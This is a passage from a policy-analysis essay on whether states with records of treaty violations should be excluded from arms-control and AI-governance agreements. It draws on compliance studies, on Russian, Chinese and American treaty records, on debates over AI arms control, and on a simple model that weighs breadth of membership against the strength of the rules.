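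A handful of cases can't show how often exclusion works. Researchers would need to compare states that lost their rights with similar states that acted the same way and kept them. Syria has no such counterpart, because no other OPCW member had ever received this penalty, as an Associated Press report in Newsday noted. Well-known cases are also unrepresentative, because they leave out any government that quietly changes course after a private threat of suspension, which would be the clearest success.

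In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas study a far larger set of cases, covering both forced suspension and voluntary withdrawal across 198 states and 534 organisations over more than a century. They conclude that exit is often a way of bargaining for change rather than a final break. They also find that leaving damages a state's reputation and its cooperation with others.

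That is useful evidence that suspension has consequences, but it does not show that suspended states change their conduct. Statistical studies also face selection bias, since members do not choose their targets at random. They tend to suspend states whose behaviour is already very bad, which can make suspension look useless even if it helps. Members may also wait until a suspension is likely to succeed, which would make it look more effective than it is. Powerful states can often avoid suspension, so the data contain few states like Russia, China or the United States.

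Results from other fields may not carry over to weapons either. The African Union, for example, has suspended Mali, Niger and several other members after military coups. It usually requires an elected government before a state can return, and everyone can see whether a country has held an election. But a suspended state with a hidden stockpile can falsely claim to have complied, and the other members need inspectors on its territory to find out.

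## Does a bad record predict how a state will behave in the next agreement?

Governments that exclude a state because of its record assume that it will treat a new agreement the way it treated earlier ones. This is uncertain, because a state can carry out one treaty while violating another, as the Soviet Union did. Between 1988 and 1991 it destroyed 1,846 missiles under American inspection, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required, while running a secret biological weapons programme that another treaty forbade.

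### One reputation or several

The simplest theory is that a state has a single reputation. Brewster, a legal scholar, describes a version from Andrew Guzman's book *How International Law Works*, in which only states with good reputations receive the benefits of cooperation. If this theory is right, a state's breach of one agreement is a reason for caution in all others. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reason this way in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, using Chinese trade practice and Soviet arms control to draw conclusions about AI.

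Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, object that the same state often keeps some agreements much better than others. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills. NATO's officials had no reason to worry about the unpaid dues, because they could see for themselves how the United States treated NATO.

Downs and Jones attribute most breaches to changes in how hard it is to comply. A recession, for example, makes a trade promise harder to keep but may not affect a promise about pesticides. A breach of one agreement therefore helps predict how a state will behave under another only if the same pressures affect both and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

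Suppose a state gains 10 units a year from an alliance and 4 from a fishing treaty, and the same shock raises the burden of keeping each. If the burden rises from 2 units to 6, the state breaks the fishing treaty and keeps the alliance. If it rises to 12, the state breaks both. Its fishing partners therefore learn much more when it abandons the alliance than its allies do when it breaks the fishing treaty.

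This reasoning also helps to tell prediction from punishment. A government that expects a breach cuts cooperation where the breach would hurt it most, while a government that wants to punish cuts cooperation where that will hurt the violator most. The sanctions on apartheid South Africa were meant to punish and coerce, since the governments that imposed them were not worried that South Africa would break trade agreements. Such measures may be justified even if a state's record doesn't predict its future behavior.

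A third view is that reputation matters little and governments act on their present interests and power. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, says states sign agreements "when they must, but break them when they wish". Its example is Germany in the 1920s, a democracy that secretly built and tested weapons in the Soviet Union in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. United Nations University (2026) gives this view some support, reporting that states leaving international organisations have often come to want different things from the other members and are frequently losing power relative to them.

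A state's interests can help forecast its conduct only if someone identifies them in advance, because almost any breach looks self-interested afterwards. Those interests may also depend on what other states do. Kaplow (2014), using data on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation rules, found that an institution's track record affects whether states comply. A breach may therefore be as much evidence about a failing institution as about the state that broke its rules.

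### How governments react to a withdrawal

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) tests some of these ideas on treaty withdrawals. The data cover 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty while the other parties stayed in. Schmidt compared how often two groups, the remaining parties and states outside the treaty, ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left.

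After a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining parties ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with it over the next seven years. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour significantly. This is evidence against the theory that a state has a single reputation, because every government can see a withdrawal and should have become more cautious. The theory that a state has a separate reputation for each subject doesn't fit perfectly either, since exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. Governments seem to react most strongly when a state breaks a commitment they shared.

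Reactions to the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 followed this pattern. Iran's president said the United States had destroyed mutual trust. The prime minister of Australia, which was not a party to the deal, regretted the decision but pointed out that President Trump had long promised it.

The study supports the claim that withdrawing from a treaty harms a state's relations with other governments, though only modestly. It does not show that a state which leaves one treaty is more likely to break the next, because Schmidt measured other governments' reactions rather than the state's later behavior. Withdrawal is also usually lawful and public, so the results may not apply to secret cheating.

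### Selection effects

A good record can also mislead, because governments choose which agreements to sign. A state that joins only agreements requiring what it already meant to do will keep nearly all of them, so its record is weak evidence of how it would treat a more demanding agreement.

Political scientists have argued about the size of this effect using data on international payments rather than weapons. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for things like imports. Beth Simmons found that governments that had made this promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than those that had not.

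Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at what the same governments had done before they signed. The share with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signing, from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF encouraged this by urging countries to accept the article once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug, so researchers cannot separate its effect from differences between the two groups. When von Stein corrected for motives that cannot be observed directly, the estimated effect of signing fell to about 13 points.

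Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that are willing to comply and still restrain them later, when complying becomes harder. Some governments may also reform in preparation for signing, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for those reforms.

Simmons and Hopkins also argued that most of the gap between the two estimates came from modeling choices unrelated to selection, mainly how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. With the other choices held constant, correcting for selection reduced the effect from 16.4 to 12.9 points for a country one year past its last restriction, though the margin of error around the lower figure included zero. They then matched signatories with similar non-signatories and found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

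The exchange did not settle how much of the compliance came from selection. Simmons later called the available methods "highly imperfect". Research on weapons is no clearer. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 statistical studies of whether the NPT reduces the spread of nuclear weapons, and their results differ.

Both sides of the argument give members reason to look closely at an applicant's conduct in the years just before it applied. If treaties mainly sort states by how they would behave anyway, recent conduct on the same subject is a good sign of what the applicant will do. If the prospect of joining also changes conduct, members can ask for reforms before they vote.

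### Studies of China

In *Social States* (2008), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued that taking part in institutions sometimes changed what Chinese officials wanted. One of his cases was the nuclear test ban, which China signed in 1996 even though the ban limited its ability to improve an arsenal much smaller than the American or Russian one. Johnston thought concern for China's image helped explain the decision. That is hard to prove, because a government can care about its image for entirely practical reasons.

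Johnston (2019), in *China in a World of Orders*, describes separate sets of international rules on matters such as trade, military affairs and human rights, and finds that China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. He therefore questions the idea that China either supports or rejects a single international order. For example, China strongly supports the UN and the principle of sovereignty, and uses that principle to resist rules on political rights (Johnston, 2019, *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*).

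Johnston finds a mixed record on trade. China's tariffs fell a great deal after the 1990s, and the largest drop followed its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Between 2014 and 2018, its barriers to trade in services fell in eight of 22 sectors but rose in ten, mostly by small amounts. He also lists practices that conflict with WTO rules, including weak protection of intellectual property and technology theft.

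Johnston then examines six areas in which President Clinton said in 1997 that engagement would draw China into international arrangements. He finds that China became more supportive in five of them, including arms control and trade, but not in human rights. This is evidence against dismissing China's whole record, but China might have moved in the same direction without American engagement. Johnston also wrote before China introduced export controls on critical minerals in 2023, which would probably make its trade record look worse.

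Kastner, Pearson and Rector argue that China behaves very differently from one institution to another depending on how good its alternatives are and whether the other members need it.

- If China's alternatives are poor, it invests in the institution.
- If it has good alternatives and the others can manage without it, it free-rides, meaning that it benefits while they do the work.
- If it has good alternatives and the others cannot manage without it, it holds out for concessions.

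Kastner and the same co-authors (2020) apply the idea to four subjects in a book. They conclude that China went from accepting the existing rules on global finance to holding out. In climate negotiations, it went from holding out to investing, so a forecast based on its early record there would have been wrong.

The theory's weakness is that researchers can judge a country's alternatives more easily after the event. But it usefully predicts that in export-control groups, where a consensus rule makes every member indispensable, any member with good alternatives has a reason to hold out, whatever its earlier record.

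### Russia's record

A fair comparison of the three powers requires asking the same questions about each: what it had promised, who confirmed the breach, how it defended itself and whether it behaved similarly under other agreements. Their defences matter, but accused governments have standard ways of protecting their reputations. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how they first deny a violation or call it accidental, then play down its seriousness or promise to comply in future.

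The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest breach in the comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then expanded its secret programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Russia says it ended the programme that year, but the United States maintains that Russia still has one.

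The Soviet Union also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow it. Soviet officials first said it was for tracking satellites. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, American officials told Moscow that without a verifiable correction "it will be impossible to conclude any future agreements" on strategic arms. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991.

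American officials used the Soviet record well in this case by naming one violation and asking for one correction in return for a treaty that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) finds that the outcome of such disputes depends less on technical questions than on whether both sides still see arms control as a way to protect themselves.

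By the 2010s Russia's leaders had less interest in keeping the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing such a missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty. NATO governments supported the American finding, but as American allies they were not neutral. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

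Meanwhile Russia was carrying out New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. In 2022 it refused to let inspections resume after a pandemic pause, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation but promised to stay within the limits. President Putin argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The treaty expired in February 2026.

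Some of Russia's critics have been open to further treaties despite this record. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative American think tank, called Russia's compliance poor but recommended basing any future pact on American interests and making sure Moscow understood the consequences of breaking it.

### China's record

China has been accused of stretching the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for old contracts, and Chinese companies have been accused of supplying missile technology to Pakistan after China had promised restraint. In 2016, in a case the Philippines had brought under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources across most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part in the case, and it declared the award void in its best-known defiance of a legal ruling.

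China argued that the case concerned sovereignty and maritime boundaries. The convention doesn't govern sovereignty over islands, and in 2006 China had used its right to exclude boundary disputes from compulsory arbitration. The tribunal considered these objections but decided it could rule on most of the Philippine claims. Under the convention, a tribunal decides disputes about its own jurisdiction, so China's argument for ignoring the result is weak.

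China made a similar argument about the reactors in Pakistan, saying that an earlier agreement exempted them. In each case, China accepted the rule but claimed that it did not apply. This fits the conclusion of Williams (2020) that China's flexible approach to international law lets it benefit from the existing order without seeking to change the letter of the law in most areas.

China has also cooperated at times when it had something to lose. The National Interest's *How China Sees World Order* credits it with complying with sanctions on Iran and supporting the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. China also voted for several rounds of sanctions on North Korea, its neighbour and long-standing partner, though other governments had to work hard to win its support. China says it has kept the promises it made when it joined the WTO, which is a fair claim about its tariff cuts but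 not about the non-tariff barriers that Johnston lists.

### The United States' record

In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who headed the OPCW. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining. American officials accused him of poor management and of acting without consulting governments. Bustani believed they wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have sent inspectors there and weakened the case for war. In 2003 the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears OPCW staff disputes, ruled that his dismissal was unlawful.

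In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was within the deal's limits. President Trump argued that the restrictions expired too early and did not cover Iran's missiles. The deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, so many American lawyers considered the exit lawful. The exit still left Iran with fewer of the economic benefits it had bargained for.

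The United States then withdrew from other bodies in 2025 and 2026. Sikkink, a human rights scholar at Harvard, argues that these withdrawals signal to the world that the United States is an unreliable partner, while the White House says the bodies no longer serve American interests.

Observers could have predicted many of these exits from domestic politics. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen". The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 under a Democratic president and left again in January 2026. Germany's environment minister said the US announcement that it would also leave the underlying UN climate convention was expected, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*. Arias,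 in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, notes that the United States could return to such arrangements when its politics change.

The United States also reversed its position on military AI. In 2024 it supported a UN resolution on the subject. In November 2025, under a new president, it opposed a similar one, which passed a General Assembly committee by 166 votes to 5. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected that the resolution could lead to centralised control over a critical technology. Voting against a resolution breaks no promise, but the reversal shows that one administration's position may reveal little about the next one's.

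The United States has a better record on arms reductions. It destroyed 846 missiles under the INF Treaty and met New START's limits. It also destroyed its declared chemical weapons, but finished in July 2023, 11 years after the convention's final deadline. Russia, which had a larger stockpile, missed the same deadline by five years.

### Comparing the three powers

The record looks more orderly when arranged by type of commitment.

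| Commitment | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on nuclear weapons, with inspections | Carried out the INF cuts and met New START's limits, then stopped inspections | Has joined no comparable treaty | Carried out the INF cuts and met New START's limits |
| Weapons limits without inspections | Broke the biological weapons ban; accused of breaking the INF Treaty after its inspections ended in 2001 | Accused by the United States of possible breaches of the test ban's standard | Accused by Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with launchers in Romania |
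| Rulings by international courts and tribunals | Refused to take part in a case over a seized Greenpeace ship, but later paid a settlement | Rejected the 2016 South China Sea award | Rejected a 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua |
| Staying in agreements | Left treaties on conventional forces and surveillance flights | Has rarely left | Left the INF Treaty, the Iran deal and many UN bodies |

Russia, China and the United States have all rejected the authority of a court or tribunal when they disliked the case, so that record does little to distinguish them. They differ more in how they get out of commitments. Russia has hidden violations, China has disputed what a rule covers, and the United States has openly withdrawn.

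Inspections seem to matter a good deal in Russia's case. The Soviet Union carried out the INF cuts with inspectors present, and the alleged violation came after the treaty's inspections had ended. But inspections cannot be the whole explanation, because they depend on the government's consent, and Russia stopped them under New START when relations collapsed.

These cases can't establish how often a breach in one field leads to a breach in another. They are few and well known, and the three powers have made different promises. China cannot violate nuclear limits that it never accepted. The United States has not ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, so no state could have brought a case like the Philippines' against it.

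### How specific a record must be

Governments would have made serious mistakes by refusing every agreement with a known violator. When the United States signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, it knew about the Krasnoyarsk radar and suspected the Soviet biological programme. If it had refused to sign, more than 2,600 missiles that the two countries went on to destroy would have stayed in service. American officials later concluded that in the mid-2000s Russia had begun developing a missile that the treaty banned, yet Russia met New START's limits more than a decade after that.

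A state's record is a better guide when the old and new agreements require similar things and compliance can be checked in similar ways. It is also a better guide when the state's incentives are similar and the same government, or at least the same political coalition, is in power. Russia's biological weapons programme is a strong reason to distrust another Russian promise to give up an easily hidden weapon if inspectors cannot check compliance. It is much weaker evidence that Russia would break a limit on large missiles, which satellites and inspectors can count.

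The most relevant evidence about China is how it has interpreted exemptions and unclear wording, so members negotiating with it could reasonably insist on precise definitions. When negotiating with the United States, they should ask whether both Democrats and Republicans support the agreement, since a president's signature may bind the country for only a few years.

A state's record in an unrelated field is much weaker evidence. China's rejection of the 2016 award is a reason to doubt that it would accept compulsory arbitration over something it cares about, but it is little help in predicting whether Chinese companies would follow an export rule. The American exit from climate bodies is similarly weak evidence of whether the United States would observe a verified weapons limit. It might be more useful for predicting American behavior in an agreement that the same administration also regards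 as a threat to American sovereignty.

Members should be just as careful with a clean record. The Soviet biological programme went on for nearly two decades before Moscow admitted to it, and for much of that time other governments had suspicions but little proof. If nobody could check a state's conduct, a lack of confirmed violations is weak evidence that the state kept its promises.

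## When does exclusion help, and when does inclusion?

Members deciding whether to admit a state have to compare what it would do inside the agreement with what it would do outside, so even a reliable forecast of whether it will comply would not settle the question. A state that owns half the missiles may be worth admitting even if it will probably cheat. If a state owns very few, the benefit of its probable compliance may not justify giving it a veto.

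Two polemics about China make the case for exclusion most plainly. Air Street Press, an investor's publication, argued in 2023 that Britain should keep China out of its AI safety summit. In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argued that the United States should reject AI arms control altogether. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of their survey of the current state of AI, so their article is more useful for its argument than for its facts.

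### Weakening the rules and breaking them

Air Street Press expects China to manipulate any body it joins. Its main evidence comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency where governments agree telecoms standards. China has tried to have internet standards set at the ITU instead of in bodies where companies and engineers also take part. It has also used Huawei to promote a new internet protocol that would let network operators read and block traffic. Air Street says that company delegates had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had voted as instructed, and that some had orders to obstruct study groups until the other participants accepted Chinese proposals.

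By Air Street's own account, many of these efforts had failed so far because democracies worked together to stop them. The efforts are good evidence that China tries to change rules from the inside, but weaker evidence that membership lets it succeed. Voting rules matter a lot because a member needs allies to do much damage unless the body works by consensus.

Air Street also thinks democracies should settle their own position first, since they have not agreed whether the aim is to prevent catastrophes, set common standards or widen access to AI. The risk is that China will reject rules it had no part in writing, as some participants at a workshop run by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, warned before the summit. This risk matters little if China would have refused to sign anyway.

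Dodge and Hochberg worry more about cheating. They think an AI treaty would restrain only the American side, because American companies would obey it under American law while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China.

A state outside the agreement can do openly what a member would have to do in secret. Admitting a state that then cheats therefore leaves the others worse off than excluding it only if they gave something up because they believed its promise, for instance by cutting their own forces or watching it less closely. The danger is false reassurance, which grows with the time it takes to discover a breach.

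Democracies have cheated too. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) note that the naval treaty the major powers signed in Washington after the First World War let them convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules more systematically, and one of its cruisers exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

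Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" for AI. The same model can write legal briefs or fraudulent emails, and an inspector would find no change in what the country owns when it switches from one to the other. That is a good reason to doubt a treaty on how governments use AI models. It is less persuasive against limits on hardware, because Dodge and Hochberg also want strict controls on chip exports and on access to chips through cloud services, which a government can enforce only if it can find out where the chips are and who uses them. It can get some of that information from its own companies, though, whereas a treaty inspector would need China's consent.

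### Secrets and respectability

Inspections can also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because a state must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it. Better technology does not necessarily help because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains, small satellites and AI can make espionage more effective as well as making an agreement easier to monitor.

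An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, applies the problem to AI. Suppose a data centre trains commercial models for some customers and does intelligence work for others. An inspector who came to count chips might learn about both. The complaints that inspectors would see too little and too much can therefore both be right, if no single inspection can be thorough enough to catch cheating and also limited enough to be safe.

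This objection applies to intrusive inspection, but not to every form of membership. Delegates at a summit reveal only what they choose to. Inspection is also usually mutual, so the United States would learn about Chinese sites while China learned about American ones. Which side gained more would depend on how much each already knew.

Dodge and Hochberg describe two other ways an agreement can spread knowledge. The first is by sharing technology for peaceful purposes. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, countries received nuclear technology and training, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. Members can avoid repeating this by leaving technology transfer out of the agreement, although some states may refuse to join without it. The second is through cheating, since a state that goes on developing a banned weapon learns how it works while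 honest parties do not. Excluding that state would not solve this problem, because an outsider can do the same research, but members would at least know that they may need to keep up.

Membership might also make a government look responsible when it is not. Dodge and Hochberg see China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a chance for Beijing to pose as the architect of AI governance. Air Street makes a similar complaint about the World Internet Conference, which China helped to found. Organisers of the first meeting slipped a draft communiqué under delegates' hotel doors after midnight and wanted any changes by eight the next morning.

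China founded both of these institutions, and other governments cannot stop it from founding more by excluding it from theirs. Exclusion may even lead more states to take part in China's institutions. Other governments can, however, control how strongly membership in their own institutions indicates good conduct. If an applicant must first change its laws and open its facilities, admission is some evidence of good conduct. An invitation to a summit requires neither, so the worry about undeserved respectability applies most to talks. Talks are also where a mistaken invitation is easiest to correct.

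### Making a breach cheap

If a violator is soon admitted to the next agreement on the same terms as everyone else, other governments may conclude that breaking rules has few consequences. This matters because, as Ikle (1960) argued in the classic *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

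Exclusion penalizes a state only if it wants to be a member. For a state that would rather build its weapons without interference, staying outside is more a benefit than a penalty.

Some scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, doubt that penalties matter much. The school's best-known members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, found that states generally keep their agreements and that most breaches come from vague texts, weak administrations or economic and social upheaval. They recommended clearer procedures, technical help and more openness, and warned that retaliation can set off a long series of reprisals.

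Downs and colleagues replied that the good record mostly reflects selection, because states tend to sign treaties that require little of them. They argue that penalties matter when states have a real temptation to cheat, and cite oil pollution from ships as one example. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then began to require separate tanks that keep ballast water away from oil, and to let ports detain or turn away any tanker without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect.

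The tankers' owners remained inside the system. The new rule worked because officials could see whether a ship had the required tanks, and a single port could impose the penalty without anyone else's agreement. Members can therefore impose heavy penalties for a breach without expelling anyone. But few governments have as much power over Russia, China or the United States as a port has over a tanker.

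### What inclusion can bring

The case for including a state starts from the capabilities it already has. In *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless*, a newspaper column published the week before the 2023 summit, Petropoulos argued that everyone is only as safe as the least cautious AI developer allows. He compared shutting China out to leaving the Soviet Union out of nuclear arms talks. A treaty limiting each side's weapons would have been pointless without the Soviet Union, but the comparison is weaker for a summit, which a government can attend without accepting any limit.

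Dodge and Hochberg answer that China will accept only limits that give it an advantage. Most governments sign treaties because they expect to benefit, so self-interest alone is not an objection. The more serious objection is that China, which Dodge and Hochberg consider behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, would gain by catching up while a rule held the leader back.

A second reason for inclusion is that states outside an agreement can supply dangerous models to others. Petropoulos stressed that anyone with enough computing power can copy and run such a model across a border. He also doubted that controls on chips would work for long, since developers were using existing chips about 2.5 times more efficiently each year. At that rate, a model that needed 1,000 chips to train would need only 64 three years later. If he was right, this trend would also weaken an agreement that included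 China, because its members would have to keep lowering any limit on chips to cover the same models.

Joining a group does not necessarily stop a supplier from selling. China kept building reactors in Pakistan after it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership helps only if the rules cover the sale and leave no easy exemption.

Supporters of inclusion also argue that membership can open a state to inspection. A treaty such as the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a legal right to enter a member's territory, and they kept that right in Syria after the government that had resisted them fell. The argument applies only where an agreement provides for inspectors, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the export-control groups and summits have no such provision.

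Finally, limits on weapons matter most between rivals, since close allies can usually do without them. The missile cuts under the INF Treaty are hard to reconcile with the strategist Colin Gray's claim, cited by Dodge and Hochberg, that meaningful limits between adversaries were politically impossible. Another analysis in War on the Rocks, which looks beyond American and Russian experience, finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

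*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from the research centre Perry World House, argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the details of enforcement matter. That openness can appear suddenly. According to a New Books Network summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible. Excluding a state may do little harm while its government has no interest in a deal, but members could miss an opportunity if they continue to exclude it after its government becomes interested.

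AI may be a harder case than nuclear weapons. The War on the Rocks article on inspecting AI notes that some nuclear agreements rested on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If governments think the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, they have less reason to accept parity.

### Broad membership and demanding rules

Several of these arguments depend on whether a larger membership forces weaker rules on everyone. Political scientists discuss this as a trade-off between breadth (the number of members) and depth. Downs and colleagues define depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For example, a treaty that limits a country to 100 missiles has no depth if the country never meant to build more.

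Deeper agreements need heavier penalties, because the temptation to break them grows faster than the benefit of keeping them. Downs and colleagues show this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and value gains in the next period at 95 per cent of gains in the present one. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to stop either from breaking it. Even the threat of ending the deal for ever cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

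A group might therefore achieve more by admitting only states that will seldom want to break the rules. The members would lose whatever the excluded states could have contributed, but they could set a stricter standard and enforce it. Downs and colleagues raised this possibility but wrote "We do not know" about whether states really face such a choice.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* developed the idea two years later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the reasoning with eleven states ordered from strictest to most lenient by how much pollution each would like to allow. If all eleven join and set a single limit by majority vote, the sixth state's preference wins. If only the five strictest join, the third state's preference wins, and the limit is tighter. The difference would be larger under a consensus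 rule, because the most lenient member could hold out for its own preference. Admitting all eleven states instead of five would then move the limit from the fifth state's preference to the eleventh's.

Gilligan objects that many treaties don't set a single limit for all members. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, set different targets for different countries. In his model, each state can have its own limit. In an example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty that either includes or excludes the heavy polluter.

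| Emissions | Polluter included | Polluter excluded |
|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three similar states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Heavy polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| World total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Exclusion raises total pollution by more than half. The excluded polluter makes no cut, and the three similar states cut less because they no longer receive anything from it in return.

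The model makes inclusion look easier than it often is. Gilligan assumes that a treaty fails if any invited state refuses it, which removes the temptation to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. His figures show that the polluter would be better off outside a treaty among the other four. He also designs the treaty so that every member finds it worthwhile to comply, which leaves out the problems of states with a record of cheating and members that block later decisions.

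The evidence from real treaties is mixed. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, separate depth into several features of a treaty. They find that specific obligations reduce the number of countries that take part, but they find no such effect for monitoring and enforcement. Offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes attract more members. Negotiators may therefore not need to give up inspections to gain signatures, although the study covers only which countries join, not whether they comply.

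There is some evidence from trade that widening an institution's membership makes cooperation shallower. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, by Bearce and Eldredge, finds that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the WTO, did less to promote trade between members as their membership grew. A working version of the paper links this decline to consensus decision-making and notes that a body founded without this problem can develop it as it expands. Part of the decline might instead be due to differences between the founders and the countries that joined later.

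Broader membership may be worth having even if it makes an agreement shallower. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which broad, shallow and short-lived climate agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and lasting ones. This result applies to weapons only where the total across countries is what matters, as it is with emissions.

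The trade-off should therefore be strongest in a body like the Wassenaar Arrangement, where all members share one control list and any member can block an addition to it. It should be much weaker in a treaty that sets separate limits for each state, especially if later decisions do not require consensus.

### A simple model of the choice

A rough calculation can show how these considerations combine. The model here is only an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions.

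Suppose a state holds a share *s* of some dangerous capability, such as missiles or advanced chips, and the other states hold the rest and will comply with the agreement. If they exclude the state, nothing restrains it, and the agreement controls 1 − *s* of the capability.

If they include the state, it complies with probability *p*. On average, the agreement then covers the others' share plus *ps*. But the state's presence also weakens the rules for everybody by a fraction *w*, so the agreement controls (1 − *w*)(1 − *s* + *ps*). Inclusion controls more when

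(1 − *w*)(1 − *s* + *ps*) > 1 − *s*.

Dividing both sides by 1 − *s* + *ps* and rearranging gives the largest weakening that members should accept:

*w* < *ps* / (1 − *s* + *ps*).

The table shows that limit for different values of *s* and *p*.

| State's share of the capability | 20% chance that it complies | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
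| 20% | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 44% |

If a state is as likely to cheat as to comply, how much weakening of the rules the others should accept to include it depends on its share of the capability. If it holds 2 per cent, they should exclude it if including it would weaken the rules by more than about 1 per cent. If it holds half, they can accept a weakening of up to a third. The share matters because weaker rules reduce control over everyone's holdings, whereas including a state adds control only over its own.

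A state's record affects *p*, especially its record under similar obligations and checks. Its voting rights affect *w*. A member that can veto every update might weaken the rules slightly in the first year and badly by the tenth, as new technology falls outside the control list. Members should therefore estimate *w* over the life of the agreement.

An excluded state may also comply to some extent anyway. China adopted much of the Missile Technology Control Regime's system from outside, mostly under pressure from American sanctions. If *q* is the probability that an excluded state complies, exclusion controls 1 − *s* + *qs*, and the condition becomes

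(1 − *w*)(1 − *s* + *ps*) > 1 − *s* + *qs*.

The largest acceptable weakening falls to (*p* − *q*)*s* / (1 − *s* + *ps*). For a state with half the capability and an even chance of complying as a member, a 0.3 chance of complying as a non-member (*q*) lowers the limit from 33 to 13 per cent. If membership makes the state no more likely to comply (*p* = *q*), members gain nothing by weakening the rules at all.

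The calculation counts all restraint by the other states as a gain, which is reasonable for export controls. Governments that agree not to sell a rival certain machines limit what it can buy, and have an obvious reason to keep it out of the group. But if members agree to reduce their own forces while a strong rival does not, they may end up less safe, even though the agreement controls more weapons than before. Most governments would refuse to sign such a treaty unless the rival signed too.

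### When one unrestrained holder is enough

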